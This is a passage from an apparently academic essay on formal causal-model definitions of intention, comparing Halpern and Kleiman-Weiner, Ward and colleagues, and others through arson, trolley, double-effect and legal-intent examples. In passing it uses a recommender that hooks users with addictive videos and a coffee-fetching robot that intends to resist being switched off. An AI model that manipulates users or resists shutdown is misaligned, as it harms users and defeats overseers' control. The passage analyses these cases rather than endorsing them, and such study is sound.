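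This defence works only if people state the comparison. If a robber picks the nearer of two banks that hold the same amount, then compared with robbing the other bank, he intends only a shorter walk, not the money. When the reference set also includes robbing neither bank, the money counts as intended, because he would stay at home if he were going to get it anyway.

Using only the options the agent was actually deciding between might remove the modeller's discretion, because there is a fact about what the agent was deciding, even if that is hard to establish. *Hyperintensional Intention* takes a related approach, in which people intend something only if it forms at least part of a solution to the decision problem they face, so they can intend one thing without intending everything it entails. But our robber may have decided last week to rob some bank and thought this morning only about which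 one. We would then have to analyse last week's decision as well to find out that he is after the money.

The modeller's choice of reference set can hide or reveal some of Bob's reasons, but it cannot make him intend to destroy Alice's car, at least while the utilities stay the same. Lighting the fire destroys the car for certain, Bob dislikes the loss, and nothing else in the model depends on it. Fixing the car as destroyed therefore never makes any alternative more attractive. If a set that includes the car satisfies condition 1, it still does so without the car, so the set was not minimal.

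### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

All these calculations assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use that assumption to work out what he would have done if his action had not affected the outcome, but they also doubt it. People do not carry complete probabilities and utilities in their heads, constructing them takes effort, and maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. If Bob judged each option by its worst case, for example, he would not light the fire, because the worst case is −3 if he lights it and −2 if he doesn't.

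The definition gives strange results for weakness of will. Suppose a man on a diet eats a cake that gives him pleasure worth 3 and harms his health by 5. Eating it is worth −2 and refusing it is worth 0. Refusing is already better without fixing any outcomes, so the empty set satisfies condition 1 and every larger set violates minimality. The definition therefore implies that the man intends no outcome by eating the cake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of an intended action requires the action to have at least as much expected utility as any other, so it implies that he did not even intend to eat the cake, although he plainly did not eat it by accident.

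One could reply that he valued the pleasure more at the moment he ate. This gives the right answer, but if we revise the utilities whenever someone seems to act against them, nothing he does could count against the assumption.

Ties between equally good options cause the same problem. If Bob has two equally good boxes of matches and the reference set includes using the other box, he counts as intending nothing by using this one. The modeller has to exclude from the reference set any alternative that is merely another way of doing the same thing.

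When an agent acts out of habit, the calculation and the counterfactual it was meant to capture can give different answers. Suppose a woman turns the key in her front door every night. She values being safe from burglars, so the calculation implies that she locks the door to keep them out. But if someone fitted a lock that closed by itself, she might go on turning the key for weeks. Whether we say she intends to keep burglars out therefore depends on whether we ask what would be best for her with the new lock or what she would actually do.

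Someone who acts on principle, such as a man who keeps a promise simply because he made it, may not be aiming at any further outcome. The definition can represent this by attaching utility to the action itself, but mixed motives are harder to handle. Suppose a woman gives to charity partly from duty, worth 6 to her, and partly to help people, worth 5, and what she gives up is worth 4. Giving is then worth 7. If the people would get help anyway, not giving is worth only 5, so she would still give, and the definition implies that she does not intend to help them. This is the same problem as in Louis's case, because duty alone would have been enough reason for her to give. The superset clause cannot solve it here, because her duty is not an outcome that we could add to the set.

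The modeller could add a variable for "she did her duty" and fix that as well, but would then have to say how much she would value having done her duty when she had not done it. Ashton finds a similar difficulty in the plane case, where the definition needs a utility for an insurance payout without an explosion, which the equations rule out. He asks whether such a utility function already contains causal information.

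The same question arises for Bob, whose garage is still standing in most of the settings where fixing the payment gets him the money. Suppose he values the money only if there was a fire, perhaps because the insurer would otherwise reclaim it. Fixing the payment then leaves the value of refraining at 0.6, while fixing the garage still raises it to 6. It would follow that Bob intends to burn his garage but does not intend to get paid. This is clearly wrong, and it happens because the utility function represents a causal dependence that the equations should represent. Adding a variable for the money he finally keeps would correct it.

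### Intention as commitment

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention by what an agent keeps trying to do. Central to this definition is the persistent goal, as Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. A persistent goal is one that the agent believes is not yet achieved and will not give up until he believes that he has achieved it or that it can never be achieved. Intentions are a kind of persistent goal. The theory is a logic with operators for belief and goals over time, and has no utilities.

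Cohen and Levesque also want to avoid concluding that agents intend everything they foresee. We can see the difference in how Bob responds when things go wrong. If the insurer loses his claim form, he sends another. If Alice's car survives the fire, he doesn't go back to burn it. He expected both the payment and the loss of the car, but he keeps trying only to get the payment.

Unlike the counterfactual definition, this approach can describe intentions the agent has not yet acted on, such as Bob's plan to buy a boat in the spring. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot represent how much an agent values an outcome and cannot easily express what would have happened otherwise. An observer may also have to wait for something to go wrong before seeing which goals persist.

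Persistence also causes difficulties, and Creel reports several objections by Munindar Singh. One is that a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, so he cannot intend an action he has just completed. Someone who has just knocked on a door, for example, could not intend to knock again. Singh also argues that one of the theory's theorems implies that goals come about even if the agent never tries to achieve them. Creel tries to repair the theory by adding an operator for the agent's expectations.

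People also abandon goals that they could still achieve. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes a weaker commitment, which lasts only as long as the agent's utility stays above some level. Suppose the insurer asks Bob to swear in court that the fire was an accident, and he withdraws his claim although he could still win. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, he never had a persistent goal of getting paid, because he gave it up without achieving it or finding it impossible. With the weaker commitment, he intended to get paid until the request to swear pushed his utility below that level. On the counterfactual definition, his withdrawal doesn't change why he lit the fire, which depends only on what he believed and valued that evening.

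## Which outcome is intended, and in which circumstances

Holding variables at the values an action would have given them shows which variables the agent acted to affect, but not which values he wanted them to have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because he believes that nothing else can save her from cancer. The operation is dangerous, and she dies. He operates intentionally and the operation causes her death, but he doesn't intend her to die.

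To see why the earlier test misses this, suppose the patient's survival is worth 10 to the doctor, the effort of operating is worth −1, and the operation works 30% of the time. Without it she is sure to die. Operating is then worth 2 and refraining 0. If she were guaranteed whatever outcome the operation would have produced, refraining would be worth 3, more than operating, so the doctor intends to affect whether she survives. But fixing her outcome this way means she survives in 30% of cases and dies in the other 70%. The test combines both outcomes in a single calculation, so it can't identify which one he intended.

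### The best outcome the agent thinks possible

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending a particular outcome. An agent intends to bring about a value of a variable if he intends to affect the variable, thinks his action could lead to that value, and would get at least as much expected utility from it as from any other value he thinks possible. The doctor thinks the patient may live or die and prefers that she live, so he intends her survival even if she in fact dies.

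They have doubts about this clause themselves. It seems to fit the ordinary use of "intends" when an action's results are nearly certain, but otherwise people often say "hopes". It would be strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is only 30%. People may also hope for outcomes other than the best one. The ticket holder might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years.

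Low probability alone doesn't seem to rule out intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists conditions that a definition of intent should meet. In Ward and colleagues' summary of one condition, the agent need only foresee an intended result as possible, since otherwise people could freely commit crimes that would probably fail. A man who shoots at his rival from so far away that he will probably miss is still trying to kill him. The lottery case may sound odd because the buyer has no control over the draw, rather than because the odds are long.

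Restricting intention to the best outcome is harder to defend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an agent no praise for a good outcome he did not intend. Under this restriction, a doctor who gives his patient ten more years would earn no praise for them if a complete cure was possible.

### A user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues use a version of their video recommender to object to the clause. The recommender can keep a user watching either by matching his taste or by showing him addictive content. In this version, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high reward whatever it recommended. The algorithm's utility is the number of hours played, and the numbers below are illustrative.

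| User | Probability | Hours played, addictive videos | Hours played, always comedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Asleep | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the algorithm shows addictive videos, which is worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4, and we compare this with always showing comedy, which is worth 1.0. If the hours played stayed as they are under addictive videos, comedy would also be worth 1.4, so the algorithm intends to affect the hours played. Under addictive videos, the hours played can be one or three. Three is better, so by the older clause the algorithm intends the three hours during which the user is asleep, but not the one hour during which he is awake and watching.

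This is backwards, because the algorithm can't affect whether the user falls asleep, and it chose addictive videos for their effect on users who are awake. Ward and colleagues conclude that the clause can count an outcome as intended when the agent has no influence over it, and can fail to count the outcome the agent acted to bring about.

### Guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings

Their own definition identifies the settings in which an outcome gave the agent a reason to act. In their example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. The mines may be to the east or to the west, and in each case the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go in that direction. Sometimes a submarine misses the signal, picks a direction at random and happens to enter the minefield. The spy wanted this result, but he did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened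 whatever he signalled.

To express this, Ward and colleagues use a *contextual intervention*, which replaces a variable's equation in some settings and leaves it alone in the others. An agent following a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains all of O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. The sets belonging to the variables in O all include *e*.
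2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each variable in Y held, in its own settings, at the value it would have under π), for at least one alternative policy π′ in the reference set.
3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, satisfies condition 2.

The probabilities and utilities come from the agent's subjective model, so Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention. They also offer a behavioural definition that does not require the agent's utilities.

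For the recommender, Y contains only the hours played. The table shows what always showing comedy would be worth if, in various settings, the hours were fixed at the value they would have under addictive videos.

| Settings in which the hours are held | Value of always showing comedy | At least 1.4? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | no |
| Asleep | 1.0 | no |
| Wants comedy | 1.0 | no |
| Wants drama | 1.4 | yes |
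| All three | 1.4 | yes, but not minimal |

The only minimal set contains just the setting in which the user wants drama. Compared with always showing comedy, the algorithm therefore intentionally causes viewing only in that setting, since in the other two the app would have played for just as long. If "always show drama" is added to the reference set, the algorithm also intentionally causes viewing when the user wants comedy. It does not intentionally cause viewing when the user is asleep under any comparison.

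The reference set must leave out the policy of matching the user's taste. Matching is also worth 1.4, so if it were included, condition 2 would hold without fixing any outcome, and the algorithm would count as intending nothing. This is the problem of ties again, and nothing in the model explains why the algorithm chooses addictive videos over matching.

The definition gives the right answer for the doctor. If the patient were sure to survive in the settings where the operation works, refraining would be worth 3, more than the 2 he gets from operating. He therefore intentionally causes her survival in those settings. Making her death certain in the other settings adds nothing to the value of refraining, because she would die there anyway. He therefore never intentionally causes her death.

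Bob's reason for lighting the fire also applies only in some settings. If the payment were certain whenever the wiring is sound and the claim uncontested, refraining would be worth 0.6 + 0.72 × 10 = 7.8, compared with 5 for lighting the fire. With faulty wiring he would have been paid anyway, so he does not intentionally cause the payment in that case. We calculated earlier that, given the fire and the payment, the wiring was sound with probability 0.9, so this is also the probability that Bob intentionally caused the payment.

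### Plans that fail and second reasons

Tying intention to settings causes trouble when a plan fails. Suppose that the wiring is sound, Bob lights the fire, the garage burns, and the insurer refuses to pay. Surely Bob still burned down his garage intentionally. But in this setting the burning gains him nothing and destroys Alice's car, which he didn't want. Holding the garage at "burned" there makes refraining less attractive, so a minimal set never includes the setting. The definition therefore implies that Bob intentionally burned his garage if the insurer paid, but not if it refused.

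Ashton also requires that intent not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this condition because it uses the agent's subjective model rather than the facts. This works for someone who sticks pins into a doll to injure an enemy, because in his model he injures her. It doesn't resolve Bob's case, because he knew all along that the insurer might refuse.

One could instead ask whether the agent intended the outcome in any setting he thought possible, and whether his action caused it in the actual one. Bob's burning of the garage would pass both tests. Unfortunately, so would a submarine going east after misreading the spy's signal for the western minefield, because the spy intends "east" in other settings. To avoid this, the modeller would have to replace the direction with a variable for whether the submarine enters the minefield.

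Guaranteeing only the successes can also hide an agent's other reasons. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that is equally likely to improve a patient's health, which he values at 20, or damage it, which he values at −16. He also gets a fee worth 1 and loses 0.5 by operating. His alternative, not operating, is worth 0. The effect on health is worth 2 on average, so operating is worth 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. Either the health effect or the fee alone would have been enough reason to operate.

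By the older test, the surgeon intends to affect both the patient's health and the fee. Refraining would be worth 2 if only the effect on health were fixed, 1 if only the fee were, and 3 if both were, and only the last exceeds the 2.5 he expects from operating. Under the newer definition, we can fix the patient's health in just the settings where the operation succeeds. Refraining is then worth 10, because it gives him the chance of a cure without the risk of harm. The fee is therefore never part of a minimal set, and he doesn't intentionally cause its payment in any setting. This is a counterexample to Ward and colleagues' claim that whenever an agent intends to influence a variable in the older sense, there is some setting in which he intentionally causes its outcome.

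### Why an intended outcome must have been caused

Ward and colleagues use the requirement of minimal settings to prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's subjective model.

Because the set is minimal, the outcome in this setting would have been different under the alternative policy, with the other guaranteed outcomes held fixed. Otherwise, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and we could remove the setting from the set. This satisfies the main condition for an actual cause, which allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the action. The remaining conditions hold because the action and the outcome both occur in that setting, and because a single decision has no smaller parts.

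Ward and colleagues' own proof is simpler and holds no other variables fixed. In effect it uses the but-for test, and leads them to the stronger claim that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. That claim is right for the sleeping user but wrong when someone is waiting to bring about the outcome another way.

In Frankfurt's story, Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if he doesn't. Suppose Jones knows this and values Smith's death at 10, the distress of shooting Smith at −5, and using the poison at −1. Poisoning is then worth 9 to him, and refraining is worth 10 − 5 = 5 because Black would make him shoot Smith. If only the death were guaranteed, refraining would still be worth 5, because Black would still make Jones shoot. If only the absence of a shooting were guaranteed, refraining would be worth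 0, because Smith would live. With both guaranteed, refraining is worth 10, which exceeds 9. The pair is minimal, so by the definition Jones intentionally causes Smith's death, although Smith would have died whatever Jones did. This seems the right verdict, and it is consistent with the theorem about actual causes but not with the stronger claim.

### What lies between the decision and the utility

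Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome's variable lies on a path of arrows in the causal graph from the decision to a utility variable. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the variable takes the same value under every policy, so fixing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the variable to a utility variable, fixing it may change the variable but can't change the agent's utility. In both cases we could drop the variable from any set that contained it, so no minimal set contains it.

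They also prove a converse, that for any graph with such a path, there are equations and probabilities under which some policy intentionally causes an outcome of the variable. In the proof's example, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the agent's utility depends only on the last. An agent that chooses the high action over the low one intends every step in the chain, because guaranteeing a high value at any step would make the low action just as good. Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot is a more natural example. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off, and it intends all three as means to the coffee.

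The converse guarantees only that some equations would make the outcome intended, and the actual equations may not be among them. In Bob's model, a path runs from his decision through the garage and Alice's car to his utility because he dislikes destroying the car, but the loss is still a side effect. If Bob didn't care about the car, the arrow from the car to his utility would disappear, and the graph alone would show that he didn't intend to destroy it. Because he regrets the loss, we have to do the calculation. The graph doesn't show whether he likes or dislikes an outcome, how much it matters to him, or which policy he chose.

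Ward and colleagues compare their definition with the *instrumental control incentive*, which Everitt and others defined in 2021. As Ward and colleagues restate it, the agent has this incentive on a variable if, for every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if that variable alone responded as though the agent had taken some particular action. In other words, separate control over the variable would matter to the agent. The condition on the graph is the same as for intention, but once we know the equations, a variable can meet one definition and not the other.

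Bob has an incentive of this kind on Alice's car. Suppose he lights the fire but the risk to the car is the same as if he had not. The car is then lost with probability 0.1 instead of 1, and his expected utility rises from 5 to 8 − 0.2 − 1 = 6.8. He would like to control the car's fate separately because he would use that control to save it, so the incentive does not show that he intended the loss.

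An agent can also intend an outcome when there is no such incentive on it. Suppose addictive videos hook the user, who will then watch anything. Matching videos to the user's taste is an optimal policy, and it gains nothing from hooking him because he watches anyway, so there is no incentive on the variable for being hooked. Now suppose an algorithm shows addictive videos, and the alternative is to always show comedy. That alternative is worth 1.0, but it would be worth 1.4 if users who want drama were going to be hooked anyway. The algorithm therefore intends to hook those users.

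A designer can use the incentive to find out what an agent would benefit from controlling under every optimal policy. If a particular system has adopted one of several equally good policies, the designer also needs to ask what that system intends.

### Other definitions

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that identifying the outcomes a reinforcement learning agent intends is not completely straightforward, even for someone who knows the reward function from which it learns its behaviour. The paper describes a definition, which Quillien and German tested with good results, under which an agent intended an outcome if its attitude towards that outcome caused it. This correctly implies that the algorithm did not intend the user to fall asleep, because its reward for long sessions doesn't send anybody to sleep. Stated so briefly, however, the definition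 wrongly implies that Louis intended to kill the pedestrian, because his wish for his uncle's death did cause the death, through his nervousness. The definition would also have to require that the attitude cause the outcome by giving the agent a reason for what it did.

Compagno and Zennaro model intention without utilities. Their *intentional intervention* sets the agent's action according to the value a goal variable would have had if the agent had not intervened. For example, a person turns on a heater if the room would otherwise be cold. A twin network represents this with two copies of the system, one left alone and one that includes the person's action. The action need not be optimal or even rational, so this approach could describe a dieter who eats cake against his better judgement.

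This approach requires a strong assumption about what the agent can detect. If Bob's goal variable is the payment, he lights the fire whenever he would otherwise not be paid. He therefore refrains when faulty wiring is about to start a fire and the insurer won't contest the claim, but he could do this only if he knew both facts in advance. A person with a thermometer can get the information they need before acting, whereas Bob has to act without it. The basic version also allows only one goal variable, so it cannot represent Louis's wish to kill both Rufus and Sibella. In *Intents in Actions*, Compagno and Zennaro leave multiple goals to future work. They also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, and say, citing Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), that more complex or controversial systems would have to be modeled with the agent's beliefs taken into account.

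### More than one decision

Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work. For now, they represent a plan as a single choice of policy and treat that choice as the commitment that Ashton requires before someone can intend the result of a future action.

The choice of reference set matters more when we treat a whole plan as one decision. Suppose Bob gets paid only if he also files a claim a week after the fire, and filing costs him nothing. His policy is to light the fire and then file. If the reference set contains only the policy of doing neither, guaranteeing that the garage burns does not make that alternative attractive, because Bob still gets nothing without filing. He would then intend the payment but not the burning, even though the burning is his means of getting paid. If the reference set also includes the policy of not lighting the fire but filing a claim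 if the garage happens to burn, guaranteeing the burning raises the value of refraining to 6, so he does intend the burning. The reference set therefore needs policies under which Bob would respond sensibly to whatever we guarantee. If filing is a separate decision, we also have to say whether he expects to go through with it.

*Towards Responsible AI* instead follows an agent over time, using a numerical measure called the intention quotient. An agent shows commitment to a goal if the quotient stays high from some point onwards and falls significantly only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. At the moment Bob lit the fire, the paper's criterion of making an outcome as probable as possible could not distinguish the payment from the loss of Alice's car. A week later it might, because filing the claim makes the payment more likely and does not affect the car.

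## How the drawing of the model changes the verdict

Every definition so far starts from a list of variables that someone has chosen. Two modellers can agree on all the facts of a case and on what the agent wanted, yet reach different verdicts about what he intended, because one used a single variable where the other used two.

### Hitting a man and killing him

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. An agent can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before the five, so the trolley will reach them unless the man's body stops it. People usually find pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop.

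Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner analyse both versions, assuming little more than that the agent prefers fewer deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that each death has a utility of −1 for him and the act of pulling the lever has a utility of −0.1. In both versions, the total utility is then −1.1 if he pulls the lever and −5 if he does nothing.

On the ordinary side track, if the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, which is better than diverting the trolley, so the agent intends to save them. If the man were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6, which is worse than diverting the trolley, so his death is a side effect. Adding a separate variable for the trolley hitting him doesn't change the verdict, because neither the hit nor his death helps save the five.

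In the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before reaching the five. The second and third variables each take the value of the first. If the trolley were certain to hit the man, he would die and it would stop even if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing would then be worth −1, which is better than the −1.1 for pulling the lever. If only the man's death were certain, the trolley would go on to kill the five, and doing nothing would be worth −6. The agent who pulls the lever therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

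Suppose the modeller leaves out the hit and writes that the trolley stops if and only if the man dies. Guaranteeing the death then stops the trolley, so doing nothing is again worth −1, and the agent intends to kill the man.

| Case | Variables for the man | The agent intends | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side track | hit and death | saving the five | the hit, the death |
| Loop | hit and death | the hit, saving the five | the death |
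| Loop | death only | the death, saving the five | none |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. An unimaginative agent would then intend a death that a more imaginative one would not, even though both pull the same lever for the same reason.

A better argument for separate variables for the hit and the death is that they describe the mechanism correctly. The trolley stops because the man's body is in its way, and it would stop even if he lived. The death does matter in another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's variants, where the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They conclude that the agent then intends both to kill him and to save the five. A separate variable for the hit would not change that conclusion, because only the man's death protects the ten.

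### A student with two rewards

Splitting a variable can also add to what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who will get good grades if she studies, and a job if she gets good grades. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility and studying subtracts 1, for a net gain of 19. Either reward alone would be enough to make her study.

| Guaranteed | Value of not studying | At least 19? |
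| --- | --- | --- |
| Job | 10 | no |
| Grades | 20 | yes |
| Grades and job | 20 | yes, but not minimal |

Good grades lead to the job, so guaranteeing the grades is enough, and the job is never in a minimal set. By the definition, the student does not intend to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is wrong, so they add a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades and assign it the value that the grades had. Guaranteeing only the accomplishment or only the job makes not studying worth 10, while guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. The pair is minimal, so she now intends to get the job, and she still intends to get the grades.

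The same problem would arise if Bob enjoyed watching his garage burn. Suppose the blaze is worth 5 to him. Lighting the fire is then worth 10, but refraining with the payment guaranteed is worth only 8.3, so this second motive means he no longer counts as intending the payment. He counts as intending it again if the model includes a separate variable for his enjoyment.

These cases suggest that when an agent values something for its own sake and it also leads to something else he values, the model should include a separate variable for his enjoyment of it. But the modeller then has to suppose that the student could feel the accomplishment without the grades, much as Ashton had to imagine an insurance payout without an explosion. Adding a variable also doesn't always make the verdict more convincing, since in the loop case the extra variable allows the agent to deny that he meant to kill.

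### The uncle in the road

Sometimes the agent's model has one variable too many. In an example from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs the uncle over. Both main papers conclude that Louis did not intend this killing, but for different reasons.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that running over the pedestrian was not an intended action, because Louis thought the pedestrian was almost certainly a stranger and would have preferred to miss him. Ward and colleagues instead base their answer on Louis's own model, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are two people and killing one does not kill the other.

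We can test these explanations by changing the story. Suppose Louis recognises his uncle in the road just before his nerves make him lose control. His model now contains one person, and he would rather hit him than miss, so neither explanation applies, yet he still doesn't kill his uncle intentionally. The same is true of Davidson's climber, who knows that his companion is on the rope and drops him because the thought of doing so unnerves him.

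Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle the climber by also requiring that an agent have an alternative to any action he intends. By the time the climber's grip failed, he had no alternative. The same requirement works for the revised Louis, but the result depends on which actions the modeller lists as available. They admit this about someone who acts with a gun to his head. He intends the act if the model includes the option of refusing and dying, but not otherwise.

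A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after a deliberate act. Suppose Louis shoots at his uncle and misses, but the noise startles a horse, which tramples the uncle to death. Louis had a choice, knew whom he was shooting at and wanted him dead. He tried to kill his uncle, but it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives an unstable answer here. Suppose Louis thinks he has a 50% chance of hitting his uncle and a 1% chance of missing but startling the horse, and values the death at 10. If the effort of shooting subtracts 1, shooting is worth 5.1 − 1 = 4.1. Guaranteeing the death only where the bullet hits makes refraining worth 5, which is more than 4.1, so the minimal set leaves out the horse and he does not intentionally cause the trampling. If the effort subtracts only 0.05, shooting is worth 5.05, which is more than 5, so the minimal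 set has to include the horse and the trampling becomes intentional. The effort of pulling a trigger shouldn't determine whether Louis intended the trampling. The definition lacks a condition that the death come about roughly as he planned, and the model represents nothing of his plan beyond the action he chose.

### How close is too close?

The loop agent's claim that he meant to hit the man but not to kill him belongs to an old dispute about the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of something good when it would forbid causing the same harm as a means. In a standard illustration, Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill children in a nearby school, while Terror Bomber attacks the school so that the children's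 deaths will weaken the enemy.

The philosopher Philippa Foot saw how easily someone could abuse the distinction between what we intend and what we merely foresee. She imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and they might claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about Terror Bomber, who needs his victims only to seem dead.

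Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, describes the worry that what looks like an intended bad effect is really an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen bad one. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) notes that the doctrine of double effect is meant to support humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing, yet a sophisticated terror bomber might not count as an intentional killer.

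*Plans and their Accomplishment* offers Bennett a simple reply, which is that Terror Bomber makes his victims seem dead by making them dead, so he intends their deaths. In a causal model, this reply corresponds to a chain of arrows from the bomb to the deaths, then to the appearance of death, and then to the enemy's surrender. Bennett's version needs a fork, in which the blast leaves the bodies broken and still, and their condition causes both the deaths and the appearance of death. The loop with separate variables has the same shape.

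We can choose between the chain and the fork by asking whether the enemy would still believe the victims were dead if the victims were alive but lay just as still. Presumably it would, so the fork is more accurate, and on the causal definitions Bennett is right about what the bomber intends. Even *Plans and their Accomplishment* grants that the simple reply does not answer more sophisticated cases.

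Insisting on the chain also creates a problem for self-defense. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers someone who can stop a potentially lethal attacker only with a flame-thrower. Followers of Thomas Aquinas would say that she may intend only to incapacitate him while foreseeing that he will die. But if Terror Bomber intends to kill as a means of making people seem dead, the defender may have to admit that she intends to kill as a means of incapacitating her attacker.

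Treating two outcomes as inseparable whenever the first makes the second almost certain would erase the distinction between Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber that the rule is meant to preserve. Both would count as intending the children's deaths, because Strategic Bomber is just as sure as Terror Bomber that the children will die.

A narrower rule would join two outcomes only if one of them consists in the other instead of causing it. Causal models give this rule some support, because an intervention must be able to set one variable while leaving the other equations alone. No intervention could leave the man in the cave in pieces but alive. That is a principled reason why "in pieces" and "dead" should not be separate variables, and so the explorers intend his death. But people can survive a collision, and they can lie still without being dead, so the agent in the loop and Terror Bomber keep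 their excuse under this rule.

Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) revises the doctrine without changing the account of intention. His version counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him admitting that in some cases the agent intends neither the harm "nor anything itself causally very close to it". In the loop, the agent intends to hit the man or to kill him, depending on how the modeller draws the case, and Quinn's doctrine counts against pulling the lever either way. On the ordinary side track, the agent intends nothing that involves the man, so this objection does not apply.

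This makes the moral verdict much less sensitive to how finely the modeller divides up the harm. The modeller still has to describe the outcome as involving a person. If the variable were "something heavy blocks the track", the agent might claim to intend only that and call the man's involvement a further side effect. That excuse is less plausible because the heavy object is the man.

The bomber example raises a different difficulty about what belongs in the model. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story leaves open whether the two bombers live in identical worlds. If they don't, the differences between the worlds might explain our moral judgements without the doctrine of double effect. Suppose the worlds are identical, one bomb destroys both the plant and the school, and either loss would make the enemy surrender. If each bomber values surrender at 10, the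 children's deaths at −2 and the mission at −1, bombing is worth 7. Not bombing would be worth 10 if the plant were certain to be destroyed anyway, and 8 if the children were certain to die anyway. Both values exceed 7, so both bombers intend both outcomes under the causal definitions. These definitions can separate the bombers only if they have different beliefs or different values.

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Michael Bratman as saying that he is mainly interested in the commonsense psychology behind the distinction between intended and foreseen effects, and that one can accept this psychology without giving the distinction so much moral weight. That psychology might separate two bombers with the same beliefs and values if only one of them had planned his mission around the school. If the enemy evacuated the children, that bomber would have to change his plan, while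 the other could carry on. An influence model would need to represent those plans in some way to capture the difference.

Causal models therefore make part of the closeness problem easier to solve. Once two modellers agree on the variables, they can argue about whether the arrows form a chain or a fork, which is a question of fact. They can also rule out pairs of variables that no intervention could separate. But an intervention could separate many outcomes that seem too close to count separately in moral judgement, so a modeller who wants to treat them as one needs a moral reason.

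### How the law treats foreseen harm

*Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, begins with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then say you're not responsible for its death. Similarly, criminal law often holds people responsible for a harm whether it was a means or a very close side effect, so there is no need to decide which it was.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* explains that the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, ranks four states of mind. Someone causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligence does not require awareness of the risk. In English law, purpose corresponds to direct intent and knowledge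 roughly to oblique intent.

English courts have been reluctant to define direct intent for juries. For oblique intent, they use the direction from *R v Woollin*, under which a jury may not infer intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this.

| The man's death | Causal definition | Model Penal Code | English law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
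| Loop, one variable | intended | purpose | direct intent |
| Loop, separate variables | side effect | knowledge | oblique intent |
| Ordinary side track | side effect | knowledge | oblique intent |

In England, oblique intent can be enough for murder, so how one draws the loop matters little. But the agent in the ordinary side-track case also knows that the man will die. If the law is to treat this agent more leniently, it must do so for some reason other than a lack of intent, such as the lives he saved.

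The distinction matters more when the law requires purpose. In *Washington v. Davis*, the US Supreme Court held that a law with a racially discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if legislators intended it to discriminate. Suppose legislators wanted to exclude the residents of certain districts, knowing that nearly all of those residents belonged to one race. A court would have to decide whether excluding the residents was so close to excluding the race that intending the first counted as intending the second.

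Whether a result counts as obliquely intended can also depend on how the model is drawn. The legal scholar J. C. Smith discussed a father who throws his child from a burning house to save the child's life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. Smith argued that a person should not count as obliquely intending a result that his purpose was to avoid. Ashton's formal definition similarly rules out oblique intent for any outcome that belongs to a variable the agent intends to affect.

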